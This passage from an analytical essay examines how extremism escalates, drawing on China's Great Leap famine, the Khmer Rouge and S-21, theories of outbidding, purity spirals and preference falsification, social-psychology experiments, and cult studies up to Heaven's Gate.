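Most of these officials were not deluded about the harvest, though a few surely believed the records they announced. Some may still have believed in communism or hoped that the Leap would eventually succeed. We cannot tell from county statistics which officials were believers and which were frightened men who behaved like believers. But the results show that extreme conduct on an enormous scale doesn't require sincere belief from most of the people who carry it out. A county secretary who took the last grain from a village may simply have been afraid, like many of the deputies who let the Prairial law pass, or have hoped for promotion.

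Individual character still made some difference. Bramall (2011), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, argues from county data that the zealotry of the party's leaders contributed a great deal to the deaths in Sichuan, but that blaming Mao and the leadership alone is unconvincing. According to Gooch, Bramall found no county characteristic that explained why some counties suffered so much more than others, and concluded that much depended on who happened to be in charge. In their study, He and Wu did find such a characteristic, the purge, but it accounts for only part of the variation.

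### How much depended on Mao's convictions?

Officials who are afraid of their leader will exaggerate whatever he seems to want. In 1958 Chinese officials competed to report the highest grain yields because Mao had staked his authority on a leap in production. If he had wanted accurate figures as badly, the same fear might have produced more honest reports. His convictions therefore mattered a great deal, even if few of his subordinates shared them. The hardest question is how long he kept them despite the evidence.

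Mao knew by late autumn 1958 that people had starved, as Bernstein describes in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006). He condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest, and he recognized that the pressure on officials to prove they were not rightists was a major cause of these abuses. He demanded that officials correct them, but he would not give up the Leap.

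In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan, where the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, gave Mao a long letter that criticized the Leap's radicalism and false harvest reports but did not mention famine. Mao purged him, began a new and extremely harsh campaign against rightists, and revived the Leap. Officials who had been thinking of correcting earlier false reports now knew that Mao had purged a defence minister who had criticized them. Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about 4 million people in 1959 and 10 million in 1960.

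Fan and colleagues argue that Mao did not grasp the extent of the famine until the end of 1960. China's net grain exports reached 4.16 million tonnes in 1959, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s, which makes little sense if the leaders knew that the countryside was starving. Beijing had reacted differently to earlier shortages. When floods ruined crops in Hubei in 1954, it cut the province's deliveries from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent grain in. Between 1954 and 1962, provincial deliveries fell when harvests did, except in 1959 and 1960. Late in 1960 Mao asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw, apparently because he no longer trusted his colleagues' reports.

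Exporting grain during a famine can also be a sign of indifference. Mao remarked in 1959 that it was better for half the people to die so that the other half could eat, although some scholars think he was speaking figuratively about cutting the number of industrial projects. The decision to plant less grain is stronger evidence that he believed there was a surplus, since it would have made no sense otherwise. But he proposed it in 1958, so it is weak evidence of what he believed in 1960.

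Ignorance is a weak defence for Mao, because he helped to cause it. He had been told about false reports and had himself linked deaths to the fear of being called a rightist, and he then made that fear worse. After Lushan, hardly anyone could safely give him the information that might have changed his mind. When he finally accepted that there was a famine, the same party hierarchy reduced its grain demands and began importing food. It could probably have done so in 1959, when the state still held large stocks.

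## Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge and the case for a perfect society at any cost

Seventeen years after Mao launched the Great Leap, the Communist Party of Kampuchea set out to transform Cambodia even faster. Its forces, known as the Khmer Rouge, won a five-year civil war on 17 April 1975 and began driving the people of Phnom Penh, the capital, into the countryside that morning. Under its secretary, Pol Pot, the party also emptied the other towns, closed the banks and markets, abolished money and confiscated private property. By January 1979, when a Vietnamese invasion ended its rule, about a fifth of the population had died.

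### The plan and the harvest

According to Dy's *The Four Year Plan (1977-1980)*, the party wanted to end urban life and build a new Cambodia on rice, and hastily wrote its first Four-Year Plan in early 1976. The plan required an average yield of three tonnes of rice per hectare, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes as far more than the country had ever produced. The prewar average was about one tonne.

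These figures are for paddy, the unmilled grain. Party documents generally assumed that milling would turn 60% of its weight into edible rice, so the planners could expect 1.8 tonnes of rice from each hectare. Heder and Pheana (2026), in *Kampuchea-China Economic Relations as Indicated by Official Democratic Kampuchea Records*, think the real proportion was lower, perhaps 50%. At that rate, a hectare that produced its pre-war tonne of paddy would give 0.5 tonnes of rice, or 28% of the plan.

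The party tried to close the gap with collective labour. Country Studies' *The Economy under the Khmer Rouge, 1975-79* puts the working day at ten to twelve hours, and sometimes longer. Up to 40,000 people at a time worked on one dam in the centre of the country, according to the *Summary of Judgement in Case 002/02* (2018) from the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), a UN-backed court that tried a few of the surviving leaders. The judges found that supervisors at another dam threatened workers who failed to carry out their assignments with reduced rations or death. People from the towns, whom the party called "New People", suffered especially badly.

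### How bad harvests produced enemies

The ECCC's *Judgement* (2010) on the head of the S-21 prison describes how the party's youth magazine urged young officials to reach three tonnes per hectare through self-reliance and hard work. This made the target a test of commitment. If leaders never consider that a plan might be wrong, they blame every poor harvest on the people who carried it out.

In December 1976 the party's leaders acknowledged food shortages and blamed hidden enemies. Ieng Thirith, the minister of social affairs, had toured the north-west. She later told the journalist Elizabeth Becker that she had found sick and homeless people working in the fields there, contrary to what she believed were Pol Pot's instructions. She concluded that enemy agents had infiltrated the leadership.

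Chinese officials had covered up bad harvests with false reports and then accused farmers of hiding grain. Cambodia's leaders also had a prison that produced false evidence of a conspiracy. S-21 occupied a former high school in Phnom Penh, and its surviving records list 12,273 prisoners, though the judges thought the true number was considerably higher. Of those listed, 81% were soldiers from the party's own army or officials of its government. The staff were to kill every prisoner, but only after obtaining a confession. The prison's head, Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch, rejected any confession that lacked detail or did not name other traitors. He sent the confessions he accepted to his superiors, who used them to decide whom to arrest next.

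Bou Meng, a survivor, told the court that interrogators beat him and demanded to know who had introduced him to the CIA, though he did not know what the CIA was. Another survivor, Chum Mey, sometimes invented stories to make the torture less severe, according to DC-Cam's *Duch Final Judgment*. Duch knew that much of what he passed on was false.

A procedure like this can appear to uncover a growing conspiracy where none exists. Suppose it starts with ten innocent prisoners, and each confession leads to an average of 1.5 arrests. The second round has 15 prisoners, the third about 23 and the eleventh about 577. The only limit on this growth is how many of the named people the leaders choose to arrest.

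The indictment, in the ECCC's *S-21 Security Centre*, alleges that more than 80 people from the old Northern Zone were arrested in the month after the arrest of its former head, Koy Thuon, and that he had named some of those later purged. But the leaders may have wanted to get rid of his associates anyway. The judges in Duch's case found that confessions also served the leaders politically by justifying arrests, so the leaders probably used some names more as a pretext than as a lead.

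The S-21 archive holds over 4,000 confessions, which are nearly worthless as evidence of plots but very good evidence of how the prison operated, since Duch wrote orders for further torture on them. His own testimony calls for more caution, since the judges did not believe his claim that an army commander's letters about prisoners had reached him only through his superiors. The party's most incriminating paper is a decision of 30 March 1976 that gave four groups of officials authority to kill. The historian David Chandler told the court that the party made only six or seven copies, of which one survives. Heder and Pheana treat much of the party's other writing, including its internal magazines, as propaganda about what it wanted to be true or wanted others to believe.

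### How many people died?

Cambodia held no census between 1962 and 1998, so every estimate of the death toll depends on reconstructing the population in between. Kiernan (2003), in *The Demography of Genocide in Southeast Asia*, starts with 7.89 million people in April 1975 and assumes growth of 1% a year under the regime's harsh conditions. That would have given 8.21 million by January 1979. Subtracting an estimate of 6.36 million survivors leaves 1.85 million deaths. Adding up the losses for each ethnic and regional group instead gives 1.67 million.

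Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, objects that readers cannot tell from such figures how uncertain they are. Heuveline simulated the population forward from the 1962 census 100 times and backward from the 1998 census 100 times, each time drawing birth, death and migration rates at random from plausible ranges. Pairing every forward run with every backward run produced 10,000 possible histories. In each history, the excess deaths are those beyond what ordinary mortality would have caused. Cambodia Tribunal Monitor's *KRT Releases Demographic Survey Results* (2010) reports a third estimate, made by demographers working for the tribunal.

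| Estimate | Excess deaths | Violent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Kiernan | 1.67–1.87 million | Not given |
| Tribunal's demographers | 1.75–2.2 million | 0.8–1.3 million |
| Heuveline, median (95% range) | 1.90 million (1.20–2.76) | 1.09 million (0.73–1.46) |

Kiernan's range is narrow because it spans only a few point estimates. Heuveline's range better reflects how little anyone knows, although it depends on judgements about which rates are plausible.

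Heuveline separated violent deaths from the rest by looking for losses whose pattern by age and sex did not match hunger and disease. More than 80% of the people who died violently were male. Violence, which here includes combat as well as executions, probably caused more than half of the excess deaths, whereas most victims of China's famine starved. A disastrous farming plan therefore cannot explain the Cambodian deaths by itself.

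### The utopian argument

If a revolution could create a perfect society that lasted for ever, its benefits would accumulate until they outweighed any finite harm, even millions of deaths. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin described this reasoning in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988) and attributed it to Lenin, Trotsky, Mao and, for all he knew, Pol Pot.

Berlin was right to hedge, because although the Khmer Rouge did promise a new society, in public they tended to deny its costs rather than defend them. Heder and Pheana quote a radio broadcast claiming that the people driven out of the cities were "happy" to be returning to their birthplaces. The argument shows how such a policy could seem right to an intelligent person, but it doesn't show what Pol Pot thought.

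The utopian argument assumes that a perfect society is possible and will last, that the planners know how to create it, and that no gentler method would work. It also assumes that benefits to future people can make up for killing people now. Someone who held life sacred would reject that last assumption. The argument is closer to fanaticism in the decision theorist's sense, since it allows any good to be traded for a large enough gain.

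Small changes to the assumptions have large effects. If the new society has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it will last 50 years on average. If peaceful reform would produce the same society 20 years later, violence gains only those 20 years. And if reform has some chance of leading to permanent perfection, both reform and violence offer an infinite expected benefit, so the choice depends on which is more likely to succeed.

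### Popper, Scott and Berlin

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody knows enough to redesign a whole society. When everything changes at once, planners cannot tell which measure caused which result. They also need enormous power, and because any great upheaval makes many people complain, they learn to ignore complaints, including those that would have revealed a mistake. Popper recommended gradual reform instead, changing one institution at a time and correcting it as the results came in.

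Cambodia's rulers made it almost impossible to correct mistakes. Party bodies could report only to their superiors and were forbidden to communicate with one another, so two districts with failing crops could not discuss the problem. The party boasted of self-reliance but hid its trade records even from most of its members. According to Chinese trade statistics that Heder and Pheana reproduce, Cambodia imported about $186 million of goods from China between 1975 and 1979, possibly including gifts, and exported $45 million.

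In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argues that central planners know so little partly because states simplify societies to count and control them, discarding the practical knowledge of people on the spot. Heder and Pheana mention that Cambodian farmers grow rice in six ecosystems, yet the party wanted an average of three tonnes per hectare everywhere. Scott's account doesn't fit perfectly, because his typical planner has great faith in scientific experts, while the Khmer Rouge distrusted educated people and killed many of them.

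Berlin himself replies that a perfect society is impossible even in principle. Liberty conflicts with equality, and justice with mercy, so any society must sacrifice some of one ultimate value for another. This seems right, but a utopian could give up on perfection and aim for a society that is much better and lasts for centuries, which might still seem to justify terrible harm.

The Khmer Rouge's most plainly mistaken assumption in Cambodia was that their leaders knew what they were doing. The society they built also lasted less than four years. Neither fact settles whether a perfect society is possible, because Berlin's point is about values, and the success or failure of a harvest can't test it. A plan for a whole country has to work with the officials it actually has, so it is no defense to say that the plan was sound and officials ruined it.

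All three replies are compatible with ambitious reform. The campaign that eradicated smallpox was worldwide, but its organizers could change their methods, and they shifted from mass vaccination towards tracing and containing outbreaks when that worked better. Popper even accepted violent revolution against a tyranny, provided its aim was democracy. His advice is harder to apply when delay is a grave wrong. Several American states abolished slavery gradually, which left people enslaved for decades. Popper's advice to remove urgent evils would favour immediate abolition, but his preference for small, reversible steps might not.

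### Why did the regime kill so many people?

Historians disagree about how much of the killing racism explains. Kiernan gives it a central place, but much depends on estimates of the number of Chams, a Muslim minority. The historian Michael Vickery estimated about 191,000 in 1975 and 180,000 in 1979, a loss of around 6%. Kiernan puts the 1975 figure at 250,000, working partly from a 1955 electoral roll, and concludes that 36% died, compared with 18.7% of ethnic Khmers. The Chams therefore fared better than the majority on Vickery's figures, but died at almost twice the majority's rate on Kiernan's. Kiernan's reconstruction is more thorough, but the 90,000 Cham deaths he estimates are only about 5% of his total, so hostility to Chams cannot explain most of the deaths.

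The court convicted the party's deputy secretary, Nuon Chea, of genocide against both the Chams and the Vietnamese, and the head of state, Khieu Samphan, of genocide against the Vietnamese. Ciorciari explains in *Introductory Note to Case 002/02 Against Khieu Samphan* that the legal definition of genocide did not cover the Khmer majority. The appeal judges also rejected Khieu Samphan's defence that the socialist revolution was simply a political plan, because officials had committed crimes on a massive scale while carrying it out.

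War and American bombing help explain how the party came to power. The court found that the bombing drove North Vietnamese troops deeper into Cambodia and made the country's crisis worse. The fighting also left the economy nearly at a standstill, so some hunger was likely in 1975 under any government. But the party emptied the cities and abolished money after defeating the old regime, so ideology explains those decisions better than the war and bombing do.

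The party's doctrine explains the killing only indirectly. *Communist Party of Kampuchea Policies on Class and on Dealing with Enemies* (Heder, 2012) shows that before 1975 the party told its officials to win over landlords where possible, and never to blame people for being unhappy about food shortages. Yet party histories described opponents of the new cooperatives as spies and bandits whom the party had "smashed". The doctrine allowed for mercy, but it also made it easy to explain resistance as the work of enemies.

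Chandler stresses a "culture of obedience" and the dehumanization of victims, according to University of California Press's page on *Voices from S-21*. Duch recruited about 60 poor, barely educated teenagers because he thought he could train them as he wished, and he told the court he had turned gentle boys cruel. This helps explain how the leaders found people to do the killing, but not why the leaders wanted it done.

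Fear of rivals best explains S-21, where most of the prisoners came from the party's own ranks. The threat was partly real, since Cambodia was fighting Vietnam, and the leaders widened their definition of an enemy as that conflict grew. But the prisoners on the S-21 lists account for only about 1% of the violent deaths Heuveline estimated. The other victims died mostly in places that left far fewer records, so it is much harder to tell how many of them the leaders feared.

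## How rivals for a cause push one another to extremes

Most of the prisoners at S-21 had served the party that killed them, and they had no way to prove their loyalty. Loyalty is a state of mind, so leaders and comrades have to infer it from what people do. Repeating a slogan shows very little, because anyone can do it. A member who wants others to believe him has to do something a half-hearted person would avoid, such as handing over his savings or breaking with his family. Economists call this costly signalling. Denouncing a friend can serve the same purpose.

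A sacrifice signals commitment only while some members don't make it. Once everyone in a movement has given up alcohol, abstaining no longer shows special commitment, though drinking now looks like treachery. Members who want to stand out have to give up something harder. This is outbidding, in which rivals for the same supporters or favour each take a more extreme position than the last. A purity spiral is outbidding inside a group, where members prove their loyalty by making stricter demands and accusing the less strict. Doubters could slow the spiral by objecting, but objecting makes them suspects, so most keep quiet or leave.

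### Nine members and three expulsions

Suppose a group has nine members, each with a different zeal score from 1 to 9, and expels its least zealous member every month. After three months, the members who scored 1, 2 and 3 are gone and average zeal has risen from 5 to 6.5, although nobody has changed their mind. The average would have risen just as much if those three had resigned in disgust.

Now suppose that each expulsion frightens the survivors into acting one point more zealously than before.

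| Expulsions so far | Members left | Average zeal if nobody changes | Average zeal shown with signalling | Zeal shown by the next to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 7 |

The member who started at 4 now behaves like a 7 and is still next in line. His extra effort did not protect him, because everyone else matched it and the ranking stayed the same. The average rose by 4.5 points, 3 of which came from signalling. The members' private zeal still averages 6.5, unless acting more zealous than they were has changed what they believe.

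The group has also lost a third of its members. If it needs numbers to win an election or a war, it can't keep losing members like this for long.

### Parties that compete for one ethnic group

Political scientists used outbidding to explain why democracy so often failed in newly independent countries with deep ethnic divisions. In *Politics in Plural Societies* (1972), Alvin Rabushka and Kenneth Shepsle described a coalition of several ethnic groups that holds together by staying vague about the issues that divide them. Ambitious politicians outside the coalition accuse their own group's leaders of betraying the group. The leaders cannot match these rivals' promises without losing their coalition partners, so the coalition breaks up.

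Donald Horowitz explained in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985) why the pressure on ethnic parties comes mainly from the militant side. If hardly anyone votes across ethnic lines, a party gains little by being moderate, but it can lose many votes to a more militant party from the same group. In Sri Lanka, S. W. R. D. Bandaranaike won the 1956 election after promising to make Sinhala the only official language. The next year he agreed to make concessions to the Tamil minority. Opposition politicians and Buddhist monks campaigned against the agreement, and he abandoned it in 1958.

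Competition for votes does not by itself push parties all the way to the extreme. Imagine that a group's voters are spread evenly from 0 (conciliatory) to 10 (militant), and that its only party stands at 3 to keep its partners in another group. A new party at 4 would win everyone above 3.5, or 65% of the group. The old party could reply by moving to 5, but any further move towards the militant end would lose votes, so the race would stop in the middle of the group. It would continue only if militants counted for more than other voters, perhaps because they give more money or do the fighting, or if the campaign itself made voters more militant.

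### Why strict demands can strengthen a sect

Demands for sacrifice can also help a group without leading to a spiral. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, argues that strange rules and apparently wasteful prohibitions help religious groups succeed by deterring free riders, who enjoy other members' enthusiasm and help while contributing little. Requiring odd clothing or banning dancing makes membership unattractive to them. It also makes life outside the group less appealing, so those who stay contribute more to the group. Iannaccone and Berman, in *Religious extremism*, add that this arrangement best suits people with few opportunities elsewhere, such as those with low wages or little education.

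People might join strict groups simply because they like strictness. To test the theory without religion, Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013), in *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, put 120 students in groups of four and gave each student ten tokens. A student earned 1 experimental dollar for each token kept. Giving a token to the group instead earned each of the four members 0.40, or 1.60 in all. Each student earned the most by giving nothing, even though the group earned the most if everyone gave everything.

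In another version, students could choose to make the tokens they kept worth less, anywhere from 0.95 down to 0.55. The experimenters grouped students who had made similar choices and applied each group's average to all its members. Lowering the value of kept tokens reduces a student's own income, but it also makes giving cheaper. A token given away returns 0.40 to the giver, so giving it away costs 0.55 when a kept token is worth 0.95, but only 0.15 when a kept token is worth 0.55.

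Among students who had already played the ordinary game, those in groups that accepted more than the minimum sacrifice gave an average of 3.75 tokens, compared with 1.34 in the other groups. Students whose answers marked them as free riders chose a sacrifice about one time in six, while the other types chose one between 42% and 59% of the time. Students earned slightly more on average where the sacrifice was greater, though one who sacrificed could still end up with ungenerous partners and lose money. The groups had no doctrine, leader or enemy, so a pointless sacrifice seems to be enough to attract more cooperative people.

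In this theory, a group has no reason to keep raising its demands once it has driven off the free riders. That fits the Amish, who have been strict for generations. But a change from outside can give a group a new reason to demand more. Iannaccone and Berman describe how the Israeli government and Jews abroad increased their support for ultra-Orthodox communities over three decades. In that time, men came to spend about ten more years in religious study, and women had two more children on average. Iannaccone and Berman think the communities had to demand more because the subsidies had made membership attractive to less committed people. A simpler explanation is that the money let men study for longer and helped families afford more children.

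Most strict sects put their energy into schools, clinics and mutual aid. But the same screening of recruits is useful to a violent group, because its members need comrades who will not run away or inform on them.

### Flattery and concealed opinions

When people compete for the favour of one ruler, their praise can grow more extravagant and count for less. The political scientist Xavier Marquez took this idea from Aloys Winterling's biography of Caligula and developed it in a blog post, *Flattery Inflation* (2011). The early Roman emperors had far more soldiers and money than any of the 600 or so senators, who were still nominally their social equals. A senator could show special loyalty by informing on colleagues or praising the emperor, and so gain an office or a good marriage. The others then had to match his praise. Hundreds of senators crowded into the emperor's house each morning to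 pose as his friends, and none could safely vote against an extravagant resolution in his honour. This competition for status lowered the standing of the whole Senate.

The emperors didn't always gain from this either, because they could no longer tell supporters from schemers. Tiberius detested flattery and banned some honours, but he was so unclear about his wishes that senators kept misjudging them, and each mistake gave someone else a chance to denounce the senator who made it. Caligula showed restraint at first but later encouraged the escalating flattery. When senators compared him to a god, he made them worship him. This made plotting harder, because an enemy could use any frank remark against the speaker, but the humiliation also contributed to his downfall.

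Ridiculous praise is a more convincing sign of loyalty to a leader than sensible praise. *Flattery inflation* (Farrell, 2025) draws on Marquez's later work to explain that people who humiliate themselves in public lose the respect of others, and so show that they care about the leader's opinion instead. Courtiers of Kim Jong-il claimed that he had mastered teleportation to avoid American satellites. But if the rewards for such claims are large enough, or silence is dangerous enough, opportunists will make them as readily as believers. Chinese officials competed in a similar way in 1958 by announcing record harvests, and those who announced the largest were not necessarily the most loyal to Mao.

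The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for the gap between what people think and what they say in public. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that each person who conceals an opinion makes it look rarer, which gives others more reason to conceal it too. His 1991 example shows how opposition can stay hidden for years and then appear within days. In a society of ten people, one will protest whatever the others do. Two more will join once 20% are protesting, a fourth at 30%, a fifth at 40%, and so on up to the ninth at 80%, but the tenth will never join. At first only one person protests, because 10% is not enough to bring in anyone else.

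If some grievance lowers the second person's requirement to 10%, he joins. That makes 20%, which brings in the third person, whose arrival brings in the fourth. Soon nine out of ten are protesting, although only one person's requirement has changed. The same arithmetic applies to a group of apparent fanatics, who may look unanimous when most of them are waiting for someone else to object.

### Punishing people who tell the truth

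People in a purity spiral can hide their disagreement by staying silent, but they also attack dissenters they privately agree with. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, produced a mild version of this with wine. They told 52 students that they had qualified for a "high art appreciation group" and asked them each to rate three cups. The first two held the same wine, and the third held that wine with vinegar added. Before answering, each student saw computer-generated ratings attributed to four other tasters. All four praised the first cup and rated the second much lower, on average even lower than the one with vinegar. After the student answered, a fifth invented taster correctly gave the first two cups the same rating.

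Of the 51 students whose data survived, 27 rated the second cup below the first. Everyone then graded the other tasters' ability. Students who had gone along with the group graded its members above the lone dissenter when the grades were public, but graded the dissenter higher when the grades were secret. Students did not learn whether their grades would be public until they had rated the wine, so knowing this could not have affected who conformed.

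Eleven students rated the second cup above the first, so people sometimes tasted a difference that wasn't there. Some of the 27 may therefore have been honestly mistaken. Such mistakes can't easily explain why public and secret grades differed, but allowing for them means the result depends on very few people.

A second experiment, with 76 students, used a deliberately meaningless essay by the physicist Alan Sokal, which the researchers attributed to a Harvard philosopher. Students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56 out of 4, while those who rated it after four invented admirers had done so gave it 2.73. As in the first experiment, students who had praised the essay marked the lone critic down in public, but in secret they graded the critic about the same as the admirers.

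Attacking a dissenter can make the attacker look sincere. In a third study, 45 students guessed what someone who had publicly praised the essay really thought of it. Their average guess was 7.73 out of 10 if that person had also given a critic a low grade, and 6.31 otherwise. People may be harder to fool in other situations, since audiences often quickly suspect that someone who enforces a rule secretly breaks it, as Kim and Zuckerman Sivan point out in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*.

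The students also had limits on what they would say. In a pilot with 18 of them, the invented tasters praised the vinegary wine, and the students ignored them. Willer and colleagues conclude that false enforcement may occur only when people have some doubt about the truth, unless the pressure is much stronger than in their laboratory. The students had nothing to lose by grading a stranger, and the grade did the stranger little harm. A frightened official has far more reason to join in an accusation, but he may also feel far more guilt about it.

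Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) had earlier used a computer model to study how such enforcement spreads. In *The Emperor’s Dilemma*, a few fanatics support a rule that nearly everyone else opposes. The rule does not catch on if all the simulated people can see one another, but if they see only their neighbours, a few fanatics can dominate one neighbourhood, whose members then pressure the next. Adding more fanatics, or more links between distant neighbourhoods, made this spread less likely. According to Willer and colleagues, the rule collapsed when people could come to believe in it. That may be because sincere believers have nothing to prove, so they stop policing others once everyone complies.

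### Discussion among people who already agree

People's private opinions can also become more extreme when nobody is accusing anyone. After a discussion, members of a group tend to hold a stronger version of the view that most of them held before, which psychologists call group polarization. In 1970 David Myers and George Bishop had high-school students discuss race in groups that were either relatively prejudiced or relatively unprejudiced, and the gap between the two kinds of group widened.

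David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie ran a similar experiment in Colorado (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007). About 60 people discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in ten small groups, half of them from liberal Boulder and half from conservative Colorado Springs. Participants recorded their opinions anonymously before and after the discussions. The Boulder groups moved to the left, the Colorado Springs groups moved to the right, and members of each group ended up agreeing more with one another. Because the answers were anonymous, the participants had probably changed their minds and weren't just going along with their group.

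One explanation for why like-minded groups become more extreme is that discussion gives people a lopsided set of arguments. Suppose each of six people knows two arguments for a treaty and one against it. If the arguments in favour are all different but the argument against is the same, everyone ends the discussion knowing twelve arguments for the treaty and one against, and is more confident as a result. Another explanation, closer to how rivals outbid one another, is that people want to be at least as committed as their companions, so those who find they are less committed than average become more so.

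Group polarization depends on who takes part in the discussion. Participants in James Fishkin's deliberative polls, which mix people of different views and provide balanced briefing material and trained moderators, do not consistently move to the extremes. Movements that expel or silence their critics create the opposite conditions. In the nine-member example, each expulsion raises the average and removes the person most likely to offer a contrary argument.

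### Does competition make militant groups more violent?

Conrad and Greene note that Hamas is the standard example of outbidding among militant groups. The organization it grew out of had opposed violence against Israel for decades and concentrated on personal piety. According to Iannaccone and Berman, it turned to violence during the first Palestinian uprising, when secular nationalists threatened to take its popular support. Its strict organization changed much less than its view of violence, which suggests that competition affected how the group used its members' commitment more than how committed they were.

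A famous case cannot show that competition usually has this effect. In a 2012 comparison of many countries, Michael Findley and Joseph Young found little support for outbidding as a general cause of terrorism. Other researchers have found more violence where there was more competition, and at least one study has found less. Conrad and Spaniel (2021), in *The Evidence*, used data on every country from 1970 to 2015 and found that the relationship between the number of active groups and total violence supported the outbidding theory.

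Countries with more groups may have more attacks for reasons other than rivalry. If each group carries out ten attacks a year, a country with three groups will have 30 attacks and a country with one will have ten, even if no group responds to the others. Violence may also cause groups to split, which would raise their number. Evidence that each group becomes more violent as rivals appear would be more convincing.

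Counting attacks can also miss outbidding. Conrad and Greene argue that competition should affect the kind of violence more than the amount. For example, a group trying to attract attention might switch from sabotaging power lines to bombing buses without carrying out more attacks.

*Tug of War* defines outbidding as the use of terrorism, which uses up a group's resources, to become more popular than a rival, but it doesn't assume that more competition always means more violence. A weak group that expects to lose whatever it does may save its resources, and its stronger rival can then do less too. If groups escalate when they are closely matched and hold back when they aren't, a study that averages over both cases could find no link between competition and violence.

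### When rivals become more moderate

In Northern Ireland, the Democratic Unionist Party and Sinn Féin overtook their more moderate rivals in 2003, and in 2007 the two formed a government together. The theory of ethnic outbidding would have predicted growing extremism instead. Paul Mitchell, Geoffrey Evans and Brendan O'Leary argued in 2009 that the power-sharing rules help to explain why this didn't happen. A party could hold office only alongside the other community's representatives, so voters could choose the toughest negotiator without wanting the negotiations to fail. Both parties softened their policies while presenting themselves as the strongest defenders of their side.

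Rivals generally have a reason to moderate when they need people outside the group as voters, allies or donors. In the earlier example, the party at 3 was moderate because it needed partners from another group. Staying at 3 may be worth more to it than winning back its own militants if those partners can deliver enough votes, but if they can deliver nothing, it should move to 5.

Adam Smith thought the number of competitors mattered too. David Hume had argued that competition between preachers inflames their followers, and that a state should pay the clergy to make them lazy. Smith replied that zeal is dangerous when a society has one sect, or two or three large ones, but harmless when it has hundreds, because each sect is surrounded by rivals and has to learn moderation. Iannaccone and Berman think history has supported Smith, especially in the United States.

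Having many competitors cannot be enough to prevent escalation, since Rome had hundreds of senators and their flattery still got out of hand. Smith's preachers had to live with one another and could look for followers anywhere, whereas the senators all needed the favour of the same man and could lose their property or their lives without it. So escalation is most likely when competitors depend on a single judge or a narrow set of supporters who reward zeal, and when coming last is dangerous. It is less likely when the judges can see results for themselves, because a general who wins battles has less need to prove his worth with speeches. The most extreme competitor doesn't always win, either. The Jacobin government executed the Hébertists for wanting harsher measures.

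When moderates leave a group caught in a purity spiral, the remaining members are more extreme on average, but the group is smaller and has to compete with whatever the moderates join next. A sect that keeps driving people away may end up with a handful of zealots and very little power. But a government that controls the borders can keep demanding more because people can't leave.

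## Field studies of cults, isolation and closed information

A sect can make leaving hard even if it doesn't physically stop anyone. Suppose a woman moves into a group's shared house. She sees less of her old friends, hears most of her news from the leader, and learns to confess her doubts as a personal failing. Before long she has handed over her savings and quarrelled with her parents, which makes it much harder to leave. When one of the leader's predictions fails, the group uses its doctrine to explain why. By then, nearly everything she hears about the group's beliefs comes from people who share them or are afraid to disagree.

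Careful reasoning may not get her out of this loop. Suppose she starts 80% confident that her leader is a prophet, and expects a true prophet's predictions to fail 10% of the time and a fraud's 95% of the time. One failure should cut her confidence to about 30%, and a second to 4%. But if the group persuades her that God usually delays what he promises in order to test the faithful, she may expect even a true prophet's predictions to fail 90% of the time. Then one failure lowers her confidence only to 79%, and five failures to 75%. Her arithmetic is correct, but she made a mistake in accepting the excuse from the leader, who benefits from it.

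In *Cults Today*, Lalich uses "cult" to mean a group whose members share a commitment to a charismatic leader and an all-embracing ideology. Many scholars prefer "new religious movement" because "cult" already sounds like a judgment of the group.

### Thought reform and bounded choice

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton gave the classic account of closed environments in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). In Hong Kong in the mid-1950s he interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese intellectuals who had been through thought reform, the Chinese Communists' programme of confession and re-education. He identified eight features of such programmes, including control over everything people hear and say, a demand for purity that nobody can satisfy, compulsory confession, and stock phrases that cut discussion short. The group also treats a person's experience as mistaken when it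 contradicts the doctrine.

Only a few of the Westerners left prison as converts, so the programme apparently changed what most of them said in captivity far more than what they believed afterwards. But Lifton met only people who had left China, and those the programme had fully persuaded were more likely to have stayed.

Lalich (2004), a sociologist who once belonged to a tightly controlled Marxist party, studied people who stay in such groups. In *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool*, she describes groups in which the leader's authority, the doctrine, the formal rules and pressure from other members reinforce one another. Devoted members have what she calls "bounded choice". They still weigh their options, but only those the group leaves open, and they can no longer imagine a life outside it. An act that looks mad to outsiders may therefore be the best option they can see.

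Her main example is Heaven's Gate. In 1975 its founders, Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Nettles, drew more than 100 followers from four public meetings. They taught that enemies would kill the two of them and that a spaceship would arrive three and a half days later to take them to a physical place called the Next Level. In April 1976 they gathered their followers at a campground in Wyoming and imposed strict rules, and at least half the group soon left. Those who stayed took new names, went long periods without speaking, and for a time reported to a central post every twelve minutes in case the leaders needed something. One rule set the diameter of a pancake. Applewhite and Nettles preferred not to give direct orders. They said what they themselves would do and told followers to decide for themselves, although everyone knew which choice was expected.

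The group also led members to see their own memories as evidence for its doctrine. Many had felt out of place before they joined, and it taught them that this was because they had come from the Next Level.

Heaven's Gate at first promised escape from death and did not plan suicide. Then its co-founder Nettles died of cancer in 1985, leaving her body behind. The members came to regard their bodies as "vehicles", and in 1994 they announced on a poster that they might have to shed them. In March 1997 they took the Hale-Bopp comet as the sign they had been waiting for, and Applewhite, the other founder, and 38 followers killed themselves. One of the followers had written that once Applewhite was gone there would be "no reason to stay a moment longer". This was a reasonable conclusion for someone who had lived with the group for years and believed he was going home.

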